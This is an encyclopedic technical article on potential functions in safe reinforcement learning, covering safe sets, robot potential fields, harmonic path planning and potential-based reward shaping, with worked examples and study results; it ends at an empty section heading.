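# Planning with potential functions for safe reinforcement learning

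## Why learning by trial and error is unsafe, and what a potential function can do about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. It suits tasks where behaviour is easier to score than to spell out, such as making a robot walk or keeping a helicopter in the air. While learning, the agent will try some actions that crash the robot or the helicopter. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent this, if possible from the first trial. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

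One family of methods uses a *potential function*, which gives each state of the system a number that measures danger or progress. The agent or its planner uses these numbers to decide what to try next. Roboticists used this approach in the 1980s to steer robots around obstacles. By 2026, researchers were learning both the danger scores and a model of the machine from data.

### Learning from reward

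The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule (possibly random) that gives the next state from the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A *policy* is a way of choosing an action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

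and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of its face value, and so does the penalty for a crash.

Many algorithms work with Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In an environment without randomness, the Q-values of the best policy satisfy

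Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and, after each real step, moves the left side towards the right. It is a model-free method: the agent never learns the rule by which states follow one another, only how well actions have turned out.

The agent has to explore to learn about actions other than the one it currently rates best. The simplest way is to act at random in a fraction ε of the steps and take the top-rated action in the rest. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this rule may crash a helicopter repeatedly. More generally, they argue that an agent exploring at random without prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

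A model-based agent estimates the transition rule from its data and tries out actions in the resulting model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) favour models because a model can predict a violation before it happens.

### A cart, a wall and a crash that comes too late to prevent

One example is a cart that rolls towards a wall. Its state is two whole numbers, the distance d to the wall in cells and the speed v in cells per step. At each step the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never to below zero), and the cart then moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes when d falls below 0. Under full braking from speed v, the cart moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v − 1)/2 cells.

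At d = 5 and v = 4 the braking distance is 6 cells, one more than the cart has. The cart brakes to speed 3 and reaches d = 2, brakes to speed 2 and reaches d = 0, then brakes to speed 1 and hits the wall. No other actions would avoid the crash, because full braking covers the least ground at every step. The crash was therefore certain three steps before it happened, when the cart was still five cells clear of the wall.

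The wall crash is a *failure state*, one that the designer has declared unacceptable. The state d = 5, v = 4 is *irrecoverable* because, although it is not yet a failure, every sequence of actions leads to one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure is certain within k steps, so the cart at d = 5, v = 4 is 3-irrecoverable. The *safe set* contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For the cart, these are the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

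Terminology varies in this field. Control theorists call the safe set the viability kernel or the maximal control-invariant set. Some papers, such as *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021), use "safe" for any state that the user has not ruled out, including irrecoverable ones, and "viable" only for states from which a safe course exists.

Refusing any action that would fail at once does not prevent failure, because the controller can still enter an irrecoverable state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller following this rule may reach a state where it has no permitted action left. For example, when the cart is at d = 5, v = 4, the rule permits all three actions, since even accelerating only brings it to d = 0. If the cart brakes, it reaches d = 2, v = 3, where braking is the only permitted action. After it brakes again, no action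 is permitted.

They also make learning from crashes slow. Suppose that a Q-learning agent starts with all estimates at zero, receives −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and stores a separate number for each pair of state and action. At d = 0, v = 2, every action ends in the wall. The update for the step before uses the *highest* of the three Q-values in that state, which stays at zero until the agent has crashed there three times, once with each action. The Q-value for braking at d = 2, v = 3 falls below zero only on the next pass, which also ends in a crash. The penalty still has to propagate back to d = 5, v = 4, and from there to whichever action brought the cart into that state. A neural network that generalises between similar states would need fewer crashes, but without other information it would still need some.

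An agent with a model could use slow runs far from the wall to learn how the cart responds, then calculate the braking distance. The engineer would have to specify what counts as a crash, and the model would have to be accurate at speeds the cart has not yet reached. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to specify only the failure states. Specifying the irrecoverable states too would require the engineer to already know the dynamics.

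Randomness complicates the definition of the safe set. Suppose the cart's brakes have a one in ten chance of doing nothing at each step. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the viability kernel for random systems as the states from which the agent can avoid failure with probability 1. Under this definition only a stationary cart is safe, because a moving cart's brakes might do nothing many times in a row, whatever its distance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) requires only that some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The state d = 6, v = 4 is safe with perfect brakes, but here the brakes must work four times in a row. The probability of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so whether the state counts as safe depends on the designer's choice of δ.

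### What to count

The simplest measure of harm in learning is the number of *unsafe trials*, the training runs in which the agent reaches a failure state or breaks a safety rule. Thomas and colleagues plot the policy's return against the running total of violations. Since a violation ends the run in their tasks, this total is also the number of unsafe trials. In Safety Gym, a robot can pass through a forbidden area and continue. By default, it incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends there, so a single unsafe trial may add dozens to the total.

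*Exposure* is the number of times the agent takes an action that could cause harm, whether or not harm follows. The cart with unreliable brakes takes four such actions to stop from d = 6, v = 4. If all four succeed, its exposure rises by four and its number of unsafe trials stays the same. Some theoretical results limit exposure rather than the number of accidents, which can be much smaller when accidents are rare.

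A paper may instead report violations *after* training, when the agent has stopped exploring. This figure is right for someone who trains in a simulator and deploys the finished policy, but it doesn't help someone whose robot learns on the factory floor. Eisele and colleagues therefore distinguish safety during training from safety at deployment, and aim for the former.

The total number of trials needed to reach a given performance also matters. An agent that crashes in 1 per cent of its trials and needs 10,000 trials crashes 100 times, the same as one that crashes in 10 per cent and needs 1,000. The last measure is the final reward, because a cart can avoid crashing by not moving at all.

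These quantities clearly diverged in a 2019 benchmark. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes in cluttered spaces, using 18 environments with three random seeds each. PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms, ignored the safety costs in these runs. The "Lagrangian" versions subtract a penalty for cost and adjust its weight during training. CPO (constrained policy optimization) tries to keep within the cost limit at every policy update. The table gives each algorithm's result as a percentage of PPO's.

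| Algorithm | Cost per step over all of training | Final cost above the limit | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 100.4% | 113.2% | 109.4% |
| CPO | 64.6% | 59.3% | 78.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 26.5% | 1.8% | 33.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5% | 2.6% | 24% |

PPO-Lagrangian's final policy removed over 97 per cent of the excess cost. But over the whole of training, PPO-Lagrangian still ran up about a quarter of PPO's cost, and it ended with about a quarter of PPO's return. Part of the gap between the two safety columns arises because the final figure counts only cost above the limit, while the training figure counts all cost. Even so, nobody could infer the harm done in training from that done by the finished policy.

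Failure counts also depend on when the counting starts. Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundredfold fewer failures than the methods they compare against, on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walker. Their algorithm begins with a set of recorded data. Two of the other methods could not use recorded data directly, so they practised for the same number of steps before the count began. This treats the methods equally, but the count excludes any failures that occurred while the initial data was being gathered.

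### A limit on average, or a rule without exceptions

Most work on safe reinforcement learning states its safety requirement as a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to maximise expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Ray and colleagues proposed this as the standard form for safe exploration. They argued against adding a fixed failure penalty to the reward instead, because the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the designer cannot tell beforehand whether a given penalty will be too small or too large.

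A limit on expected cost constrains only the average over runs. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per run, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten meets the requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also describes a much stricter constraint, in which the cost must stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. Eisele and colleagues think a limit on the average is too weak for collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic.

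A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states also limits the chance of entering one, because the probability of entering any unsafe state during a run is at most the expected number of visits. A limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of an unsafe run to at most 1 per cent. If costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero on the average is equivalent to the strict rule. But an algorithm that estimates expected cost from its own experience has to exceed the limit to find out that a policy does so, even when the limit is zero. To keep a strict rule during training, the agent needs a way to recognise a dangerous action before taking it.

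### What a potential adds

For the cart, such a way is easy to write down. Let the potential be the braking margin,

M(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2,

which is the distance left to the wall if the cart brakes as hard as it can from now on. It is a simple *safety value function*: it scores a state by how well the agent could stay clear of failure if it acted as safely as possible. The state is in the safe set exactly when M is zero or more. For a moving cart, braking leaves M unchanged, holding the speed lowers it by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. Distance alone would make a poor potential here, since it gives the same score to a cart that creeps towards the wall and to one that can no longer stop.

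A designer can use these numbers in three ways. First, a program that checks the agent's choices can block unsafe ones. At d = 9, v = 3 the margin is 6, and braking, holding and accelerating lead to margins of 6, 3 and −1. The program can therefore block acceleration, which leads straight to the irrecoverable state d = 5, v = 4, and allow the other two actions. Second, the designer can turn the potential into extra reward. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the present one. With γ = 0.9, this is −0.6 for braking, −3.3 for holding and −6.9 for accelerating. The agent gets this feedback as soon as it makes the mistake instead of several crashes later, but nothing stops it from accelerating anyway. Third, the potential can constrain a planner. A planner that looks two steps ahead from d = 9, v = 3 finds no crash if it accelerates and then holds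 the new speed, because the cart ends at d = 1, still short of the wall. Requiring every plan to end in a state with a margin of at least zero rules this plan out. Without the potential, the planner would have to look four steps ahead to find the crash, and further at higher speeds, while the errors of a learned model build up with every step of prediction.

All of this depends on the formula for M, which requires knowing how quickly the cart can brake. On an icy track where the cart loses speed only on every other step, stopping from speed 4 takes at least 12 cells instead of 6. Under the same potential, a cart at speed 4 would still count as safe 6 to 11 cells from the wall, even though it was certain to crash.

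## Potential fields for robots and the first learning agents that used them, 1986 to 1993

The cart's braking margin fits one machine on one straight track. A robot arm in a workshop has obstacles on several sides and can move around them, so a single distance no longer measures its danger. For this case, Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed a potential in which the goal attracts the robot and every obstacle repels it. The robot moves as if these forces were real. An engineer wrote down the potential, and the robot followed it downhill without any learning.

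### Where attraction and repulsion cancel

Khatib's potential is a sum of two parts. The attractive part, ½k|x − g|², grows with the distance between the robot's position x and the goal g, like the energy in a spring of stiffness k. The repulsive part depends on ρ, the shortest distance to the obstacle:

½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ is at most ρ₀, and 0 otherwise.

The repulsive potential rises without limit as the robot nears the obstacle's surface. The constant η sets its strength, and the obstacle has no effect beyond the range ρ₀. The force on the robot is the negative gradient of the total potential, which points in the direction of steepest descent. The repulsions of several obstacles add up.

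Until then, roboticists had mostly left collision avoidance to a planner, which worked far more slowly than the arm could react. Khatib's forces needed so little computation that he could put them in the control loop, which ran 225 times a second. A PUMA 560 arm used them to avoid moving obstacles that it tracked with a vision system. Khatib noted that the right ρ₀ depends on the arm's speed and its ability to decelerate, as the cart's braking distance does, but the repulsive potential itself includes only positions.

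The two forces can cancel at a point other than the goal. Suppose a wide flat wall stands between the robot and the goal, which lies 4 metres beyond the wall's near face, with k = 1, η = 10 and ρ₀ = 2. A robot directly opposite the goal and 1 metre from the wall is 5 metres from the goal, so the attraction is 5. The repulsion is η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ² = 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the robot drifts closer to the wall, the repulsion becomes stronger than the attraction and pushes it back. If it drifts away, the attraction is stronger and pulls it forward again. If it slides sideways, the attraction draws it back into line with the goal, because the wall pushes only straight outwards. The robot therefore stays there permanently, although it could have driven round the end of the wall. It is in a *local minimum*, a point where the potential is lower than anywhere nearby but not as low as at the goal.

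Khatib acknowledged that a robot could get stuck in a local minimum of the potential field, and he left this problem to a higher-level planner. A stuck robot avoids crashes but does not do its task.

Potential fields caused different problems at higher speeds. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) ran them on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram mobile robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At an opening such as a door frame, the repulsive forces from the two sides combine to push the robot straight back from the gap, which can turn it away. When CARMEL travelled along a wall, a break in the wall made it swing from side to side. In a narrow corridor, a bulge in one wall started swings that ended in a collision. Noisy sensing cannot explain the collision, because Koren and Borenstein had switched off the sonar and entered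 the obstacles into the robot's map by hand.

Koren and Borenstein attributed the oscillation to delay. It becomes more likely when the robot travels faster, its steering responds more slowly or it waits longer between updates. A repulsive force that grows steeply towards the wall does not protect a robot that cannot respond in time. They suspected that most researchers had missed this problem because those researchers worked in simulation or with slow robots. Koren and Borenstein themselves gave up potential fields altogether.

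### A potential without false minima

Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation*, got rid of the local minima by changing where the potential comes from. They fixed its value at 1 on every obstacle and at 0 on the goal, and required it to satisfy Laplace's equation everywhere in between. In two dimensions this is

∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0.

Mathematicians call a solution to Laplace's equation a *harmonic function*. If its surface curves upwards along one axis, it must curve downwards along the other. A local minimum would curve upwards along both, so the free space has none, and the lowest value lies on the boundary, at the goal. (The min-max principle covers the case where both curvatures are zero.) The robot can still reach a saddle point, where the surface is level, but a short search around it finds a way down.

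Adding up a separate harmonic potential for each obstacle gives another harmonic function, but Connolly and colleagues show why this sum fails to guide a robot correctly. Suppose a robot is in a maze with two doors, one of them open. Opening the left door and closing the right one changes the summed force by a fixed amount, whatever the inner walls look like. This change should turn the robot from right to left in one maze, but from left to right in another where the route to the left door starts on the right. No fixed amount can do both, so the potential has to be computed from the whole map.

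On a grid, Laplace's equation requires each free cell to equal the average of its four neighbours. A program can reach this state by replacing every free cell with its neighbours' average, over and over, until nothing changes. Take six cells with a wall all round them:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | block | goal |

The straight line from S to the goal runs into the block, and the only way out of S is up to A, which is further from the goal. A robot that accepts only moves towards the goal stays at S.

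For the harmonic potential, the wall and the block have the value 1, the goal has 0, and the free cells start at 1. Cell C has wall above and to the right, B to the left and the goal below, so its first average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. B then becomes (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.9375, and the sweep continues through A to S.

| Sweep | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9961 | 0.9844 | 0.9375 | 0.7500 |
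| 2 | 0.9954 | 0.9814 | 0.9297 | 0.7344 |
| 3 | 0.9952 | 0.9810 | 0.9285 | 0.7324 |
| Limit | 0.9952 | 0.9809 | 0.9282 | 0.7321 |

At each step the robot moves to the only lower neighbour, which takes it from S to A, B, C and then the goal. It arrives even though it first moves away from the goal.

Lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts (2019) describe the harmonic value of a cell as the probability that a random walk from there hits an obstacle before it reaches the goal. The exact value at S is 208/209, so a robot moving at random from S would reach the goal on average once in 209 attempts. The harmonic function therefore measures the danger to a robot that moves at random, not to one that steers.

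The potential at S in the table is only 0.0144 higher than at A, and such differences can become too small for a computer to represent. In a corridor one cell wide, the gap between the potential and 1 shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 with every cell, so after about 28 cells a 64-bit floating-point number can no longer hold it. Connolly and colleagues ran into regions where the computed potential was flat, so they switched to integers and added bits until every free cell had a lower neighbour. Two of their more complicated maps needed up to 80 bits per cell.

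Solving one maze on a 55 by 44 grid took 639 sweeps and 74 seconds on a computer of the time, after which finding each path took less than a second. If an obstacle or the goal moves, the program has to solve the whole map again. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* builds a harmonic potential differently, using panels to represent obstacles of any shape, but it also assumes a known environment.

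### Learning to mix two kinds of avoidance

A path that avoids every wall may still be slow. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Singh, Barto, Connolly and a colleague used reinforcement learning to look for faster paths. To keep the agent's performance acceptable from the start, they designed its actions to exclude most bad policies.

They computed two harmonic functions for the same map. The Dirichlet solution fixes the potential on the obstacles, as in the grid above, and a robot that follows it tends to move away from walls at a right angle. The Neumann solution instead fixes the slope across each wall at zero, so that a robot following it tends to run parallel to the wall. In each state s, the agent chose a mixing coefficient k(s) between 0 and 1, and the robot received the command

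(1 − k(s)) π_D(s) + k(s) π_N(s),

where π_D and π_N are the commands from the Dirichlet and Neumann solutions. A conventional controller turned the result into acceleration. The state consisted of the robot's position and velocity in the plane, four numbers in all, but the two harmonic functions used only the position. The agent thus had one number to choose at each step, where an agent that controls acceleration directly has to choose two.

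The robot was a simulated unit mass that could accelerate in any direction up to a maximum. One environment had two rooms joined by a corridor, and the other was a horseshoe-shaped corridor. The agent had to reach the goal region in the least time without touching the walls. Each trial began in a random state and ended when the robot entered the goal region. The agent learned k(s) by Q-learning, using a small neural network to store the Q-values.

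The learned mixture was faster than either pure policy in both environments, by a wider margin in the two-room environment than in the horseshoe. In the two-room environment, the agent learned to follow the Neumann solution in the left room and the Dirichlet solution in the right room.

Singh and colleagues also trained an agent that chose raw accelerations in the two rooms. It took more than 20,000 trials to reach the level that the harmonic agent reached in 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times. Its final solution, however, was 6 per cent better, because the harmonic method limits the agent to commands that lie between two given ones, and the fastest course may need a different command.

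They give no crash count for the harmonic agent. It had run only 100 trials when it reached the shared level, so at most 100 trials could have been unsafe by then. This bound would hold even if it had crashed in every trial, and it does not cover the rest of the learning curve, which continues to about 45,000 trials. The raw agent's 200 crashes may have occurred in fewer than 200 trials, because by their description a trial ended only at the goal and could include several crashes. The harmonic agent therefore needed far fewer trials to reach the shared level and probably crashed less along the way, but the experiment did not measure the difference in crashes.

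### How far the safety argument reaches

Singh and colleagues offer an argument about what the robot can do instead of a count. At a wall, the Dirichlet command points straight away from it and the Neumann command runs along it, so any mixture with k below 1 points at least partly away from the wall. In the open, the robot gets stuck only if the mixed command is zero, which requires the two commands to point in exactly opposite directions with lengths in the ratio k/(1 − k). The program can test for this and avoid it, and Singh and colleagues add that rounding makes an exact zero very unlikely.

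A command that never vanishes does not prove that the robot reaches the goal. Their argument treats the mixed commands as the gradient of a single surface, which the robot descends. If k varies from place to place, there may be no such surface, and the robot could keep moving without always descending. This gap affects the argument about reaching the goal, but not the one about walls.

The more serious limit is that the argument assumes the robot moves exactly as commanded. The simulated robot had mass and a maximum acceleration, so, like the cart, it could approach a wall too fast for any command to prevent a crash. At a given position, the two harmonic functions produce the same pair of commands whatever the robot's speed. Only k(s) depends on velocity, and the agent has to learn it by trial and error. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly hold under these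 physical limits, and claim only that their method reduces the risk. Neither the argument nor the crash count establishes how safe their simulated robot was.

The method also needs a complete map of the walls and the goal before the first trial. The agent with raw accelerations had to learn from experience what the two harmonic functions already contained. Part of the reduction in trials therefore came from knowledge the designer supplied.

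### Fields inside the learning algorithm

Some later researchers continued to build actions from trustworthy controllers, for instance by letting an agent switch among several that were proven safe. Others left the agent's actions unchanged and incorporated the potential field into what it learned. Bhowal's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Potential Field Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined potential fields with Q-learning in a gridworld. The agent knew its own dynamics but had no model of its surroundings, and used potential information it gathered along the way. Bhowal found that exploration became safer because the agent could recognise states of high potential as dangerous.

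Milosevic (2020), also from Delft, compared several ways of doing this on a 14 by 14 grid in *Artificial Potential Fields for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control Systems*. The agent received 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting an obstacle, and lost one point per move. A field around the obstacles subtracted 2 or 3 points per step. Milosevic applied the field to either the reward or the Q-values, and trained each agent for 350 episodes, the last 50 without random exploration. With either version, the agent still collided early on but had no collisions after episode 75, while the plain Q-learning agent kept colliding occasionally throughout training.

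A further version intervened in the agent's choices. It halved the rate of random exploration where the field was weak, and where the field was strong it forced an agent heading for an obstacle to go the opposite way. This "backtracking" agent avoided the obstacles entirely, but its early episodes ended at the limit of 300 steps, much like Khatib's robot stuck in front of the wall. The rule depends on the agent being able to reverse in a single step, which is always possible on this grid but not for a cart at speed or an aircraft.

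Milosevic then turned to a simplified model of an F-16 fighter flying at 20,000 feet at 900 feet per second. The agent's main task was to follow a changing pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls, and the field penalised it for leaving the set altitude. Over 3,000 episodes of 100 seconds each, the agent with the field in its Q-values held its altitude better than the plain agent but followed the pitch rate less well. Milosevic defined safety here as staying close to the starting altitude, so the result shows smaller altitude deviations, not fewer crashes.

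Local minima remain a concern with the classical method. *A Learning-Based Framework for Collision-Free Motion Planning* (2025) describes potential fields as requiring little computation but prone to local minima, and discusses using deep learning to improve classical planners and save engineers from choosing parameters by hand. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a small sideways force to the classical field to help the robot get past local minima.

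*Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) comes closest to the 1993 design. Its learned policy also acts through a field, but it sets the field's parameters and changes them during the task in response to force and torque readings. The 1993 agent could only mix two fixed fields, so the earlier argument that every mixture points away from the walls does not apply to the new policy. A guarantee of avoiding contact would also be wrong for tasks in which the robot has to touch things. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) uses a potential field both as part of what the robot perceives and to shape its reward. Its policies learn in simulated scenes before they control a real robot, so collisions early in training cause no damage.

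*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) measures the effect of adding a potential field to the reward by comparing 30 training runs with the field and 30 without. The researchers tested every policy on 20 goals at each of ten checkpoints and recorded when its collision rate fell to zero and stayed there.

| | With the field | Without the field |
|---|---|---|
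| Runs that reached a lasting zero | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Median training steps until then, among those runs | 15,000 | 120,000 |
| Final collision rate | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Goals reached at the end of training | 93.5% | 99.0% |

As in the two-room experiment, the robot learned faster with the field but ended with a somewhat worse result. The median of 15,000 steps is the lowest possible value, because the first checkpoint came at 15,000 steps. Sixteen of the 30 runs with the field had no collisions in any test from then on, and the slowest run needed 105,000 steps. The tests took place between stretches of training, so these figures exclude collisions while the robot was exploring, including those in the first 15,000 steps, when its policy was at its worst.

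## Potentials as extra reward, from 1999

Milosevic's potential field took points from the agent at every step near an obstacle. Extra reward of this kind can speed up learning, but it changes the task, because the agent maximises a different sum. An agent that earns a bonus for each step towards the goal, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can move in circles and collect the bonus for ever without arriving. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) illustrates this with an agent that learns to ride a bicycle, and gives a form of bonus that avoids the problem.

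The designer chooses any potential function Φ. On every step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives, on top of its usual reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the policies that are best with this bonus are exactly those that are best without it. They also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this unless the designer knows something about how the environment responds to actions and gives out rewards.

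### Why the bonuses cancel

The first half of the theorem follows from adding up the bonuses. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later potentials cancel in the same way, so only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains after N steps. If the process never ends and the potential is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, and the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). A policy can't affect the state it starts from, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged.

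The second half means that for any bonus of another form, there is an environment in which it changes the best policy. The condition about the designer's knowledge matters because, as Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, a bonus with the same expected value for every state and action would also leave the best policy unchanged. The designer needs to know the transition probabilities to construct such a bonus.

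Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that breaks the rule by rewarding the agent for any rise in potential without penalizing a fall. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells of their grid took six actions, including turns, and gave a bonus of up to 0.118 each time. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gave at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, whereas 17 of the 20 trained with the same potential in the form F did.

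### The potential at the end of an episode

Many tasks consist of episodes, which are attempts that stop at a goal, a crash or a time limit. In these tasks, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer shrinks to zero. One example is an episode with γ = 0.9 that passes through states with potentials 0, 1 and 2 before it ends.

| Step | Potential before and after | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
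| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 3, if the final potential is 0 | 2, 0 | −2 | −1.62 |
| 3, if the final potential is 3 | 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.567 |

If the final potential is 0, the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which is 0 here. If it is 3, they sum to 0.9³ × 3 = 2.187. Suppose the first ending has an original reward of 2 and the second has none. Without the bonuses, the first ending is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 after discounting and the second is worth 0. With them, the first is still worth 1.62 but the second is worth 2.187, so the agent learns to prefer the second ending, which is worse under the original reward.

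Grześ gives a starker example, in which one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward for any γ above 10/99. In earlier work Grześ had suggested giving no bonus on the last step, but the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, so this only moves the problem back one step. The remedy in the 2017 paper is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last step cancels the bonuses from the earlier steps.

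The rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit, so a state gets potential zero if the episode ends there and its usual potential if the agent passes through it in another episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps, where discounting had already reduced it to about 4 per cent of its full value.

A crash usually ends an episode, just as reaching the goal does, so the crash state must also have a potential of zero. If a designer sets it to −100 instead, the potential acts as a failure penalty and the theorem no longer applies.

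### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Shaping cannot change which policy is best, but it can change how the agent finds that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its starting Q-value for every action in a state s is higher by Φ(s). Each agent corrects its estimate after a step by a fraction of an error. For the agent with the bonus, the error is

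r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and for the agent with the raised starting values it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Because Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Given the same experiences, the two agents therefore always make the same corrections. Their Q-values in a state differ by Φ(s) for every action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order. An agent whose choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, as they do under the usual exploration rules, behaves identically in both cases.

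Suppose the cart that rolls towards a wall starts with its braking margin M as the Q-value of every action, with γ = 0.9, no reward except −1 for a crash, and a learning rate of 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one. At distance 9 and speed 3, the margin is 6, so all three actions start at 6. Trying an action for the first time replaces its estimate with 0.9 times the margin of the next state, which gives 5.4 for braking, 2.7 for holding the speed and −0.9 for accelerating. Since all three are below 6, an agent that always takes the top-rated action will try each of them once, including accelerating, after which a crash is certain. It will not accelerate there again, whereas an agent whose estimates all started at zero would need several crashes to learn this. Shaping therefore prevents repeated crashes from this state, but not the first one.

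Starting values that are too high make the agent try everything, including driving the cart into the wall, because each action it has tried looks worse than those it hasn't. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic environments, this thorough search finds the goal in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too low, the time can grow exponentially.

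The equivalence also explains why shaping has little effect on an agent that plans exactly. R-max, a model-based algorithm, treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to an imaginary state of the highest possible value, and solves the resulting model. Grześ shows that if these unknown states have zero potential, the bonuses cancel in the solution and R-max explores exactly as it would without them, no matter how informative the potential is for other states. To guide R-max, the designer has to give the unknown states different potentials, none of them negative.

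### Potentials from a symbolic plan

Designing a useful potential requires knowledge of the task, which people often have as facts and rules rather than as a number for each state. In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Grześ and Kudenko obtained these numbers from a planner. They described the task in STRIPS, a language in which each action has preconditions and effects. For example, taking a flag requires the robot and the flag to be in the same room, and the effect is that the robot has the flag.

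The test was a maze of 13 by 18 cells, divided into rooms and halls, with six flags to collect. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, and the reward was proportional to the number of flags it was carrying. The planner was given the doors between rooms and the room that held each flag, and it produced a plan of 16 moves and pick-ups. The potential of a cell was the number of plan steps the agent had completed when it reached that cell. An agent that left the plan kept the potential of the last plan state it had visited, so it lost almost nothing by exploring elsewhere.

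SARSA, a model-free method similar to Q-learning, collected at most one flag in each of ten training runs without shaping. It learned to pick up the flag on the way to the goal and ignored the rest. With the plan-based potential, it collected all six flags in some runs. DynaQ, which also learns a model and trains on experience simulated with it, averaged 5.4 flags without shaping and collected all six in every run with shaping.

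Grześ and Kudenko also computed a potential by solving the abstract task for all 448 combinations of room and collected flags. This potential contained more information than a single plan, but SARSA did worse with it. The potential rose along many routes at once, and in the run they examined, the agent visited 202 abstract states, compared with 106 with the plan. While the agent divided its time among the long routes, a short route with few flags came to look best.

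The effect of a faulty plan depended on the error. When the planner's information left out a door, the agent found the shortcut and got a large bonus for using it. When the plan relied on a door that did not exist, SARSA failed, while DynaQ still came close to the best solution. When the planner's information left out one of the flags, only DynaQ with the plan-based potential did better than the faulty plan. The maze contained no dangers, so these results concern only speed and final reward. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016) extended the method to several agents. Planning for Potential, the 2022 algorithm, also takes its potential from a plan, but one made in a safety game.

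### Scale, shift and the choice of potential

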